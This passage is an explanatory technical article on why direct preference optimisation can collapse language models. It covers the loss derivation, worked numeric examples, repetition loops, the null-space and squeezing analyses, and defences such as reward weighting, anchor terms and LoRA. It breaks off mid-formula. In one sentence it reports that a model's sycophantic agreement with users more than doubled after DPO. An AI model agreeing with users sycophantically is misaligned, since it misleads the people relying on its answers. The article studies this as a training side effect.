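# Why preference optimisation on noisy pairs can collapse a language model, and how reward weighting, supervised anchor terms and low-rank adaptation guard against it

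## What is preference optimisation, and what does it mean for a model to collapse?

Preference optimisation trains a language model from comparisons. A person or program marks one of two responses to the same prompt as better, and training makes that response more likely relative to the other. Developers usually do this late, once the model can already write and follow instructions. It often works well, but sometimes the model collapses, meaning that its text breaks down even as its training score keeps improving. It may repeat one word, give the same empty answer to every prompt, or stop answering in a usable form. Pairs with wrong or arbitrary labels are an obvious possible cause.

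### From comparisons to a loss

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole response is the product of these:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the response. A model is therefore a probability distribution over all possible responses to a prompt. Researchers call this distribution the policy, a word from reinforcement learning. Its probabilities always sum to one, so when some responses become less likely, others must become more likely.

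Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of example responses, so it needs good examples. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues note in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that people's relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. A preference pair records one such judgement as a prompt, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for winning and losing).

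To learn from pairs, one needs an assumption about how the labels arise. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every response a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and sets the probability that a judge picks $y_1$ over $y_2$ at

$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 is preferred about 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 about 95%. The model therefore treats disagreement only as random error around one shared score. It does not fit labels from annotators with opposed tastes, or from a rule that errs in a consistent direction.

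The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits a reward model to the pairs and then searches for a policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model, usually taken just after SFT. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses sampled from the policy, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate and stops it from shrinking to a single high-reward answer.

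Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) starts from the same objective and gets rid of the separate reward model. The derivation is short. For any given reward, the objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

To see why, divide the objective by $\beta$ and collect terms. Up to a constant, what remains is minus the KL divergence between $\pi$ and the distribution on the right, and a KL divergence is smallest when its two distributions are equal. So the best policy is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, and $Z(x)$ rescales the result to sum to one. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it is a sum over every possible response. But take logarithms and solve for the reward:

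$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. That leaves the probability of the observed label written in terms of the policy alone. Its negative logarithm, averaged over the pairs, is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \hat r = \beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

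with $\pi_\theta$ for the policy in training. The quantity $\hat r(x,y)$, which compares the two policies' probabilities for the response $y$, is that response's implicit reward. The chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's is the margin, and the loss depends on nothing else. (Conventions vary. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, define the margin without beta, and *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) leaves beta out of the implicit reward and normalises for length, so raw margins from different papers are rarely comparable.)

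### One pair, with numbers

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, the chosen response is "Canberra" and the rejected response is "Sydney". The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.30 and 0.40. At the start of training the policy equals the reference policy, so both implicit rewards are zero, the margin is zero and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$.

After some training, the policy gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.45 and "Sydney" 0.20. With beta at 0.1, the implicit rewards are $0.1 \times \log 1.5 \approx 0.041$ for "Canberra" and $0.1 \times \log 0.5 \approx -0.069$ for "Sydney". The margin is 0.110 and the loss is 0.640.

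The loss has hardly moved, although the model has changed its favourite answer. That is beta at work. For the margin to imply a 90% preference for "Canberra", the ratio between the two probabilities would have to grow by a factor of $9^{10}$, about 3.5 billion. (With long responses this is less absurd than it sounds, because the change is spread over hundreds of tokens.)

Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a strength proportional to $\sigma(-\text{margin})$. This weight is 0.5 at the start and 0.473 after the change above. It approaches zero as the margin grows and exceeds 0.5 when the margin is negative.

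The model can also reach a loss of 0.640 by giving "Canberra" a probability of 0.03 and "Sydney" about 0.013, which leaves about 96% for other answers. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert warns that the chosen response can lose probability in this way while the margin widens. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) tracked the combined probability of both responses as it fell during a real training run.

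Beta should limit this, since a larger beta keeps the policy closer to the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues set beta to 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. Yamamoto and Kawahara show that the ideal policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most the reward gained divided by beta. They add that this bound applies only to the ideal policy, and that a real policy can exceed it if trained too long.

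Experiments show this trade-off. *GAW-PO* (2026) tested a range of beta values and found that standard DPO performed best near 0.02 and lost almost all of its benchmark performance at the most aggressive setting. *Antislop* (2025) studied how to remove overused phrases from a model's writing. Raising beta to 1.0 reduced the damage DPO did to Gemma 3 12B, but DPO then suppressed the unwanted phrases 15.9% less.

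### Where developers use it, and where the noise comes from

The DPO paper appeared in May 2023, but according to Lambert, people didn't find data and settings that worked until about that autumn. DPO is now a common middle stage of training. For example, *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on a family of its open models, describes SFT first, then DPO, then reinforcement learning.

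The reasoning models in that family trained on 200,000 preference pairs. The developers had found that further SFT on reasoning text from a stronger model, Qwen3 32B, made their model worse. The model improved when they used such text as the chosen responses and paired it with rejected responses from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. During DPO, the 32-billion-parameter model's score rose from 66.2 to 70.7 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and from 75.8 to 81.9 on the programming test LiveCodeBench, but fell from 37.0 to 34.4 on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions. The developers also report that stopping early mattered, and they tuned the number of pairs as they would a learning rate.

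This recipe labels responses only by which model wrote them, without checking that the larger model did better in each pair. The scores support the assumption that the larger model does better on average, but some of the labels are presumably wrong.

Pairs from other sources are noisy too. Human annotators disagree, but conventional DPO assumes they all share the same preferences, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*. AI judges also make mistakes, and developers rely on them at scale. Olmo 3's DPO data includes 125,000 pairs for which GPT-4.1 picked winners and losers from the outputs of 23 models, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026).

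Chance in sampling also makes pairs noisy. A common method labels a reference answer as chosen and a single response sampled from the model as rejected, even if that response happens to be good. Yamamoto and Kawahara built 52,582 pairs this way from questions about short stories and had an AI judge check them. About two thirds of the rejected responses agreed with the reference answer on the facts, but plain DPO still trains the model to make them less likely.

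### What collapse looks like

Over-optimisation occurs when further training improves the training objective but lowers true quality. Collapse is severe over-optimisation, where outputs become trivial, repetitive, malformed or nearly constant. Where to draw the line between the two is a matter of judgement.

Rafailov and colleagues give an example of collapsed output in their appendix. Asked to summarise a post about a girl who had not answered her messages, a model wrote "girl" and then "when", over and over, almost to the end of the output. The model was trained with a cruder baseline than DPO, which raises the chosen response's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's without the weight $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, so the push does not weaken once a pair is well separated. The example illustrates the danger that DPO's weight is meant to prevent, but it is not evidence that DPO itself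 fails this way.

Loops do occur with methods closer to DPO. A model trained by Yamamoto and Kawahara answered a question about a footballer's career and then repeated "He was a player of Hungary national football team from 1996 to 1997" 113 times. The method was again a variant, which swaps the labels on pairs whose rejected response is factually right. In early runs, the swap lowered the probability of the token that ends a response. Leaving that token out of the loss reduced the looping but did not eliminate it. The AI judge still marked 98.8% of the very long answers correct because they contained the right fact, so an accuracy score alone can miss this kind of failure.

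*TD-DPO* (2026) reports that after ordinary DPO training on clinical dialogue, models produced more repetitive loops and had a lower probability of stopping where the reference response stops. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes similar problems in Meta's Llama 3, with repeated endings and abrupt stops when formatting tokens counted towards the DPO loss.

A model can also lose its output format. The short-story experiment measured this directly, since the prompt for each question asked for a final line naming one of four options. The table shows Yamamoto and Kawahara's results for one 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model after different kinds of preference training on the same pairs.

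| Training | Mean answer length (words) | Answers a program could parse | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 28 | 95.4% | 56.2% |
| DPO, lower learning rate | 15 | 97.1% | 54.6% |
| DPO, doubled learning rate | 223 | 63.9% | 47.0% |
| IPO (aims for a fixed margin) | 19 | 54.8% | 46.0% |
| KTO (labels single responses, without pairs) | 2 | 100.0% | 54.5% |
| SamPO (compares equal numbers of tokens) | 2 | 99.6% | 57.3% |

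Doubling the learning rate turned a slightly worse model into one that gave unparseable answers more than a third of the time. Each result comes from a single run, and repeat runs of the paper's own method varied by one to two points, so the small differences in accuracy mean little. The drops in parseable answers are far too large to be explained by this variation.

Empty or constant output counts as collapse when it no longer answers the prompt. KTO and SamPO are borderline cases. Both models gave only a bare answer, such as "Answer: B.", without the reasoning that the prompt had asked for. The form of the output was nearly constant, but the letter still varied with the question, and SamPO's accuracy did not fall. It seems wrong to call that collapse, although a user who wanted reasons might disagree.

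Preference optimisation can make a model worse without collapsing it. In *One Byte, One Token* (2026), DPO on a model's own samples lowered the share of overlong or repetitive outputs from 11.9% to 7.7%, as intended. But in the same run, accuracy on 300 school mathematics problems fell from 97.7% to 80.7%, and the average output tripled in length. This happened because the pairing rule favoured the shortest response, which tended to be one with no reasoning.

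Faults in fluent text are separate from collapse. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO, though such answers read normally. A model may also lose diversity and give every user much the same polished reply. Researchers often call this mode collapse, which can be confusing because each reply can be perfectly good. DPO does not always cause it. In *Olmo 3*, the chance that at least one of up to 32 attempts solved a competition problem was higher after DPO than before, which would be surprising if the attempts had all become alike.

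Developers have three main defences against collapse. They can weight the pairs, so that a pair counts for more when a reward model scores the chosen response far above the rejected one, or when a response has a large advantage, meaning it beats the average response to its prompt. They can add an anchor term, a supervised loss that keeps the chosen response likely, as Llama 3's developers did in 2024 and *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (November 2026) does with a 4-billion-parameter model. They can also limit how much training changes the model, perhaps with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains only a small adapter, as *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (2026) describes.

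## Why can the loss fall while both responses become unlikely?

The DPO loss depends only on the margin between the two responses, so it can fall while both become unlikely, as the "Canberra" example showed. We can see how far this can go by looking at which policies give the loss its lowest values, ignoring the path that training takes.

### One loss, many policies

Take a prompt with three possible responses: the chosen one, the rejected one, and "other", which stands for everything else the model might write. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.50. Suppose training ends at 0.03, 0.0002 and 0.9698. The chosen response is now ten times less likely than before and the rejected one a thousand times less likely. With beta at 0.1, the implicit rewards are

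$$0.1\log\frac{0.03}{0.30} \approx -0.230 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.1\log\frac{0.0002}{0.20} \approx -0.691.$$

The margin is 0.461, and the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.489.

What lowered the loss was the ratio of chosen to rejected, which went from 1.5 to 150. Every policy with that ratio has the same loss, so the probabilities could be $(150q,\ q,\ 1-151q)$ for any $q$ between 0 and 1/151. Here are two members of that family beside the reference policy:

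| Policy | Chosen | Rejected | Other | DPO loss | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Both responses fall | 0.03 | 0.0002 | 0.9698 | 0.489 | 0.57 |
| Chosen response rises | 0.4967 | 0.0033 | 0.50 | 0.489 | 0.24 |

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows that in Pythia-410M, a small open model, the chosen and rejected responses both became less likely while the gap between them widened.

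The last column of the table raises a puzzle. DPO comes from an objective with a KL penalty, and that penalty would distinguish the two trained policies. Where did it go? Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, answer by splitting the loss in two. For a single pair with margin $m$, the split follows from the identity $\log\sigma(m) - \log\sigma(-m) = m$:

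$$-\log\sigma(m) = -\frac{m}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\big[-\log\sigma(m) - \log\sigma(-m)\big].$$

The first term pushes the margin up. The bracket has the same value whichever response is labelled "chosen", and it is smallest at $m = 0$, so it acts as the regulariser, which keeps the policy near the reference policy. If it covered every possible pair of responses, it would reach its minimum only when all probabilities had changed by the same factor, which would have to be 1 because probabilities sum to one. But DPO computes it only on labelled pairs, where it is just as small when both responses have become a million times less likely.

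In the example, the implicit reward is 0.066 for "other" and −0.230 for the chosen response. Comparing those two would have exposed the drift, but nobody labelled that pair. The regulariser needs no labels, so Guo and colleagues extend it to the unlabelled responses, which they treat as a single response with the remaining probability. They also prove that with the full regulariser, at any optimum that exists, the probabilities of all unlabelled responses change by the same factor, while those of responses that mostly win change by a larger factor and those of responses that mostly lose by a smaller one. With a single pair, the chosen response must then gain probability, because its factor is the largest and the factors can't all be below 1.

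*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar gap in the penalty, showing that the DPO loss also follows from an altered objective that penalises only changes to the responses in the data. The KL divergence sums $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, t\log t$ over responses, where $t$ is a response's probability divided by its reference probability. The function $t \log t$ is negative between 0 and 1 and lowest at $1/e$, about 0.37. When the sum covers all responses, any probability that some lose goes to others, where $t$ exceeds 1 and the positive terms offset the negative ones. The altered objective leaves out the terms for responses outside the data, so probability can move there without this offset. Its optimum therefore leaves every response in the data with at most 37% of its reference probability, provided that some response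 outside the data has at least as high a reward.

This describes the optimum of one objective that DPO can serve, and a training run may not reach it. In the accompanying experiment, Pipano and colleagues used LoRA to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on Reddit summaries for four epochs (passes through the data). Of the chosen responses that had lost probability after the first epoch, 99.63% lost more in each of the next three. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to the original model's 51.8% of the time after one epoch, and 34.7% after four. The researchers then replaced $t\log t$ with $(\log t)^2/2$, which is lowest at $t = 1$. With this change, only 4.21% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first epoch kept losing it in each later one, and the win rate after four epochs was 51.0%. Chosen responses still lost probability on average, but less than before.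 A penalty with its minimum at 1 or above is necessary to prevent the drift, but nobody has proved it sufficient.

### A margin with no upper limit

The DPO loss does not fix the overall level of the probabilities. It also has no minimum at any finite margin $m$, because $-\log\sigma(m)$ keeps falling as $m$ grows. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) works out how this affects the KL penalty.

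If judges always prefer one response to another, the Bradley–Terry model can match that probability of 1 only with an infinite difference in reward. The formula for the best policy then gives the losing response a probability of zero, however large beta is. If a fraction $p$ of judges prefer the chosen response, the margin that minimises the expected loss is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. This is 1.39 when 80% agree, 4.60 when 99% agree, and infinite when everyone does. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds as much to the margin as going from 50% to 91%, although it gives much less information about which response is better.

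A small sample of people will often agree unanimously, even though people in general rarely do. Most pairs have only one label, so the observed fraction preferring a given response is 0 or 1 even where opinion splits 80 to 20. With three independent labels on such a pair, all three still favour the majority's choice about half the time. *C2-DPO* (2025) describes DPO as a classifier trained with cross-entropy on hard labels, which makes the loss lowest when the classifier gives the labelled choice a probability of 1.

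A separate reward model has the same infinite target. According to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, it is less affected because developers regularise it and it ends up underfitting the labels, which keeps its rewards finite and the KL penalty effective. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

Their own remedy starts from a more general objective,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Psi\big(p^*(y \succ y')\big)\big] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

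where $p^*(y \succ y')$ is the true probability that a judge prefers $y$ to $y'$, $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function, and $\tau$ plays the part of beta. Taking $\Psi(q) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$ gives the same best policy as DPO when Bradley–Terry holds, and this function has no upper bound. Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO) takes $\Psi(q) = q$, which cannot exceed 1. Up to a constant factor, its loss for a pair is

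$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2, \qquad h = \log\rho_w - \log\rho_l.$$

Here $\rho_w$ is the chosen response's probability under the policy in training divided by its probability under the reference policy, and $\rho_l$ is the same ratio for the rejected response, so $h$ is the margin without beta. The loss is zero when $h$ hits its target and rises again if $h$ overshoots.

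With two responses, a 50–50 reference policy and unanimous judges, DPO's best policy gives the winner a probability of 1 at every setting of beta. IPO's gives it $\sigma(1/(2\tau))$, which is 51% at $\tau = 10$, 62% at $\tau = 1$ and 99.3% at $\tau = 0.1$, so a larger $\tau$ keeps the policy closer to the reference. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also ran both losses on three responses with one label per pair, all consistent with a single ranking. Over 18,000 steps and ten random seeds, DPO always put all the probability on the top response, at every value of $\tau$. IPO avoided this when the regularisation was strong.

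*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) shows a drawback of the fixed target with a small example. Suppose the data contain two labels, that B beats A and that C beats B. IPO separates each pair by the target, so the gap between C and A is twice the target. Adding a label that C beats A gives further evidence for C, yet the gap between C and A shrinks to four thirds of the target, because IPO pushes the gap in every labelled pair towards the same target.

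IPO also does not solve the first problem. At $\tau = 0.1$ the target for $h$ is 5. The policy in the table under which both responses fall has an $h$ of 4.6, so it reduces IPO's loss from 25 to 0.16, close to the minimum of zero. The IPO paper acknowledges this limitation in an appendix. Its proof of a unique minimum assumes that the comparisons can include every response the policy might produce. If a third response never appears in the data, infinitely many policies minimise the loss.

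*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that the DPO problem also has exactly one solution under full coverage, meaning that every response has some chance of appearing in a comparison. No language-model dataset comes near that condition, because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length.

### Why beta does not change the destination

Because the level is free and the margin is unlimited, the loss can favour policies that almost never produce a good response. Fisch and colleagues prove this for a simple case in which no response appears in more than one pair and the policy has a separate parameter for each response. The margins are then independent of one another, and the total loss approaches its lower bound of zero only if every margin goes to infinity. This happens exactly when the probability of every rejected response goes to zero and each chosen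 response keeps some probability, however small.

In the three-response example, the loss can be much lower for a policy that makes both responses unlikely than for one that makes the chosen response more likely. With a beta of 0.1, a policy that doubles the probability of the chosen response to 0.60 and cuts that of the rejected one to 0.0001 has a loss of 0.362. If the chosen response instead falls to 0.001 and the rejected one to $10^{-12}$, "other" takes about 99.9% of the probability, yet the loss is only 0.123.

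Raising beta does not remove these solutions. The loss for a pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$, which for any positive beta approaches zero only as $h$ goes to infinity. According to Fisch and colleagues, beta can slow training's approach to the degenerate solution but cannot change which solution it approaches.

A short calculation shows what "speed" means here. Suppose gradient descent acts directly on $h$ in very small steps. With $m = \beta h$ and $t$ for training time,

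$$\frac{dh}{dt} = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta h) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m + e^m = 1 + \beta^2 t.$$

Late in training, the margin is therefore about $\log(\beta^2 t)$. It never stops growing, but each further unit takes about 2.7 times as long as the one before. Each unit also corresponds to a change of $1/\beta$ in $h$, so with a larger $\beta$ the two probabilities have moved apart less by the same late stage. Because real training stops early, a larger $\beta$ can reduce the damage in practice, as it did in *Antislop*, even though it doesn't move the minimum.

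DPO can degenerate even without the assumption that no response appears twice. In the three-response experiment above, the middle response won one comparison and lost another, and DPO still went to the extreme. The loss has no minimum at finite margins whenever a single ranking of the responses agrees with every label. This is always true of the common kind of dataset with two responses per prompt and one label per pair, even if the label is wrong, in which case the margin goes to infinity in the wrong direction. Fisch and colleagues expect the degeneration in typical datasets unless something besides beta restrains it, and they propose training on a reward model's scores, which are finite.

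### Directions in which the loss is flat

The proof by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, covers more losses and doesn't need infinite margins. It treats training on pairs as a regression problem. List every possible prompt and response, and write each pair as a row of numbers with +1 for the chosen response, −1 for the rejected one and 0 everywhere else. Call row $i$ $q_i$, and let $Q$ be the matrix of all the rows. The total loss is

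$$\sum_i g\big(\beta\, q_i^\top (\log\pi - \log\pi_{\text{ref}})\big),$$

where $g(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ gives DPO, and a squared distance from a target gives IPO.

If $Qu = 0$, adding the vector $u$ to the log-probabilities changes none of the margins, so the loss stays the same. The vectors with this property form the null space of $Q$, which is very large because $Q$ has one column per possible response but only one row per labelled pair.

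We can then take a policy that minimises the loss and move it along a direction in the null space that affects only responses in the data and makes at least one of them less likely. The probabilities may no longer sum to one, so we make up the difference with a response that appears in no pair. Its column in $Q$ contains only zeros, so changing its probability doesn't affect the loss. The resulting policy also minimises the loss, but gives probability to a response that was never compared with another. Since the size of the move can vary, there are infinitely many such policies.

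The paper's example has one prompt, three responses and two contradictory labels, one saying that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ and the other that $y_2$ beats $y_1$. Assume the reference policy gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ equal probability. The two losses add up to $-\log\sigma(m) - \log\sigma(-m)$, which is lowest at $m = 0$, where it equals $2\log 2 \approx 1.386$. The policy (0.5, 0.5, 0) has a margin of zero and reaches this minimum. So does $(\varepsilon, \varepsilon, 1-2\varepsilon)$ for every positive $\varepsilon$ up to one half. As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, the model comes to answer with $y_3$ every time, and the loss does not move. (Rafailov and colleagues write the endpoint as (0, 0, 1). Strictly, the ratio there is zero over zero, so the limit is the careful way to put it.)

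Clean preference labels do not rule out this drift. The paper presents conflicting preferences as a way to meet the harder of the proof's two conditions, that some null-space direction affects only responses in the data. But one ordinary pair already meets that condition, because lowering the log-probabilities of both responses by the same amount leaves the margin unchanged. Contradictory labels give the DPO loss a minimum at a finite margin, whereas with a single clean label the loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

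### From free probabilities to a real network

These proofs concern minima on a finite dataset, and they assume each response's probability can change independently. A network computes all its probabilities from the same weights, so an update that raises one response's probability also changes others. Fisch and colleagues argue that the simple case is more realistic than it looks, since a model may have billions of parameters and far fewer training pairs. A network could therefore plausibly represent the bad solutions, though training may not reach them.

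A model trained on a single pair may not show this effect. In an experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), training on one pair left the probabilities of other responses almost unchanged, but with many pairs, many of the chosen responses lost probability. The paper attributes the drop to similarity in meaning between responses, which lets an update meant for one response change the probabilities of others.

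Sharing can also move probability to a string that is neither the chosen nor the rejected response. Fisch and colleagues analyse a model that picks each word independently, with one weight per word. Suppose its vocabulary is "yes", "no", "it" and "is", all equally likely at first, so each three-word string has a probability of 1.6%. The chosen response is "yes it is" and the rejected one is "no it is". The shared words cancel, so DPO only raises the weight of "yes" and lowers that of "no". The chosen response first climbs to about 2.2% and then declines. When the weight of "yes" has risen 7.4-fold and that of "no" has fallen by the same factor, the chosen response is at 0.9% and the rejected one at 0.02%, while "yes yes yes" is at 47%. With further training, "yes yes yes" approaches 100%.

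In general, an upper bound on the chosen response's probability falls or stays the same at every step, and strings that repeat the most distinctive word become more likely than the chosen response. This can't fully explain the loops that collapsed models produce, because a real language model chooses each word in context, but it does show how training on a loss with no term for repetition can lead to repetitive text.

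Rafailov and colleagues tested a network with shared weights on a toy problem small enough to track every outcome. The policy makes three successive choices, each among three actions, so there are 27 possible sequences. The policy was a recurrent neural network, which takes its earlier choices as input much as a language model takes its earlier tokens. They fine-tuned it on three example sequences, then trained it on a single preference between two of them. They tried the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses with beta values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. The SLiC loss is zero once the margin reaches 1.

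Across the beta values, all three losses moved a large share of the probability to sequences outside the data, often to just a few of them. The DPO results varied. In one run the chosen sequence kept a substantial share, and three repeats also differed, as expected if many different policies minimise the same loss. A tree with one preference exaggerates how loosely the data constrain the policy, so it is weak evidence of how often language models drift this far. But the IPO and SLiC losses are both lowest at finite margins, and they still moved probability away from the labelled sequences. A finite target is therefore not enough to keep the chosen response likely, although in the same paper's language-model experiments IPO did stay closer to the reference policy than DPO.

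## Where does the lost probability go during training?

The null-space argument shows that training can move probability to responses outside the data, but not which responses will gain it. That depends on how each update works, starting with the step that turns the network's scores into probabilities.

### Pushing down one option

At each position in a text, the model computes a score, or logit, $z_i$ for every token. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

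$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a training step lowers $\log p_y$ for one unwanted token $y$. The derivative of $\log p_y$ is $1-p_y$ with respect to the token's own logit, and $-p_i$ with respect to any other logit $z_i$. A gradient step of size $\eta$ against $y$ therefore makes these changes:

$$\Delta z_y = -\eta\,(1-p_y), \qquad \Delta z_i = +\eta\,p_i \quad (i \neq y)$$

When training pushes a token's logit down, every other logit rises in proportion to its token's current probability, so the most likely alternative gets the largest boost. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves the same rule for reinforcement learning, where the push comes from a negative advantage.

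Here is one step of size 5 against the least likely of four options:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 (pushed down) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Change in logit | +3.00 | +1.50 | +0.45 | −4.95 |
| Probability after | 0.890 | 0.099 | 0.010 | 0.000005 |

Option 1 gained 0.29 in probability, but at most 0.01 of that could have come from option 4. Most of the gain came from option 2, which lost two thirds of its probability although the step did not target it.

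For a very small step, the formulas above imply that an option $i$ other than $y$ gains probability only if

$$p_i + p_y > \sum_j p_j^2.$$

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.458, so option 1 passes the test and option 2, at 0.31, fails it. When the model is confident and the unwanted option is already unlikely, the right-hand side is large and the left-hand side is small, so almost every option loses probability to the favourite. If the model instead starts with equal probabilities, every option except the unwanted one gains. Applying the same step of size 5 against option 1, from the example's original probabilities, gives about (0.05, 0.85, 0.09, 0.01), so the runner-up takes nearly all the freed probability and the others barely change.

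Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. They prove for a simple classifier that when training pushes one class down, the most likely alternative always gains probability. They also simulated a classifier with 50 classes and pushed down a class whose probability was already about 0.00001. The most likely class gained probability and all the others lost it, including three that had been fairly likely.

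DPO often adjusts the probability of responses that are already unlikely, because many datasets are off-policy, with responses written by people or other models. On-policy responses come from the model being trained, so they start with a higher probability.

### The missing probability in real models

Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in six small models from the Pythia and Qwen1.5 families, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters. They trained on 5,000 pairs from each of two public preference datasets. Throughout training, they measured the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses to 500 of the prompts. They did the same for paraphrases of both responses, answers to other questions, unrelated sentences and scrambled words.

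The probability of the chosen responses rose steadily during SFT. During DPO, the probability of every type of response measured eventually fell. As expected, rejected responses fell faster than their paraphrases, which in turn fell faster than paraphrases of the chosen responses. Because probabilities sum to one, other responses must have become more likely.

The lost probability went to tokens that already had a high probability. At each position in each chosen response, the researchers recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely next token, whether or not it matched the response. The sum of these log-probabilities rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs of DPO. By comparison, SFT had raised the log-probability of the chosen responses themselves from −130 to −90.

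*Gradient-Gated DPO* describes the same concentration on high-confidence outputs, and especially severe suppression of responses that were already unlikely. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reports that squeezing occurs in models that take images as well as text when the rejected response is an "easy negative". The loss for such a response is already small, but training still pushes its probability down disproportionately hard.

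If unlikely rejected responses cause squeezing, making them more likely before DPO should reduce it. Ren and Sutherland tested this on a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model by running SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses, then DPO as usual. Before DPO, this model was slightly worse than one trained only on chosen responses. During DPO, though, the probabilities of its other responses fell more slowly, and those of its most likely tokens rose less. After four epochs, it beat the ordinary pipeline in 69% of comparisons according to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 60% according to Claude 3 Haiku. After six, these figures had fallen to 67% and 54%.

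Ren and Sutherland hypothesise that squeezing also explains repetition. Once a phrase has appeared in a text, a language model often gives a high probability to repeating it. If repetition is the most probable continuation, squeezing makes it even more probable and weakens every alternative that would break the loop, including the token that ends the response. They found repetitive outputs after DPO in both pipelines, and fewer after SFT on both responses, but they give no counts. They also excluded degenerate outputs from the win rates, so the win rates don't measure how often either model collapsed.

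### Why the chosen response falls too

The example so far pushes down only one option, but DPO also pushes the chosen response up. When both responses are single tokens after the same prompt, the $p_i$ terms from the two pushes cancel, so the chosen logit rises, the rejected logit falls and the others do not change. If option 2 in the table is the chosen response and option 4 the rejected one, a step of size 5 on both raises option 2's probability from 0.30 to 0.98, whereas the push against one option alone lowered it to 0.10.

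Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) prove in *Unintentional Unalignment* that the chosen token never loses probability in this setting if the network's internal representation of the prompt stays fixed. Squeezing in the last layer therefore can't fully explain why the chosen response becomes less likely. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats the squeezing effect and the chosen response's fall in probability as the same thing, but the proof is a good reason to distinguish them.

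Real training differs from this setting in two ways. In longer responses, the two pushes act in different contexts after the first token that differs, so they no longer cancel. Each push also changes probabilities in other contexts, because all contexts share the network's weights.

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, give a formula for the effect of shared weights. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to all the model's weights. A DPO step on the pair moves the weights along $g_w - g_l$, so to a first approximation

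$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \approx C\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l) \approx C\,\big(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big),$$

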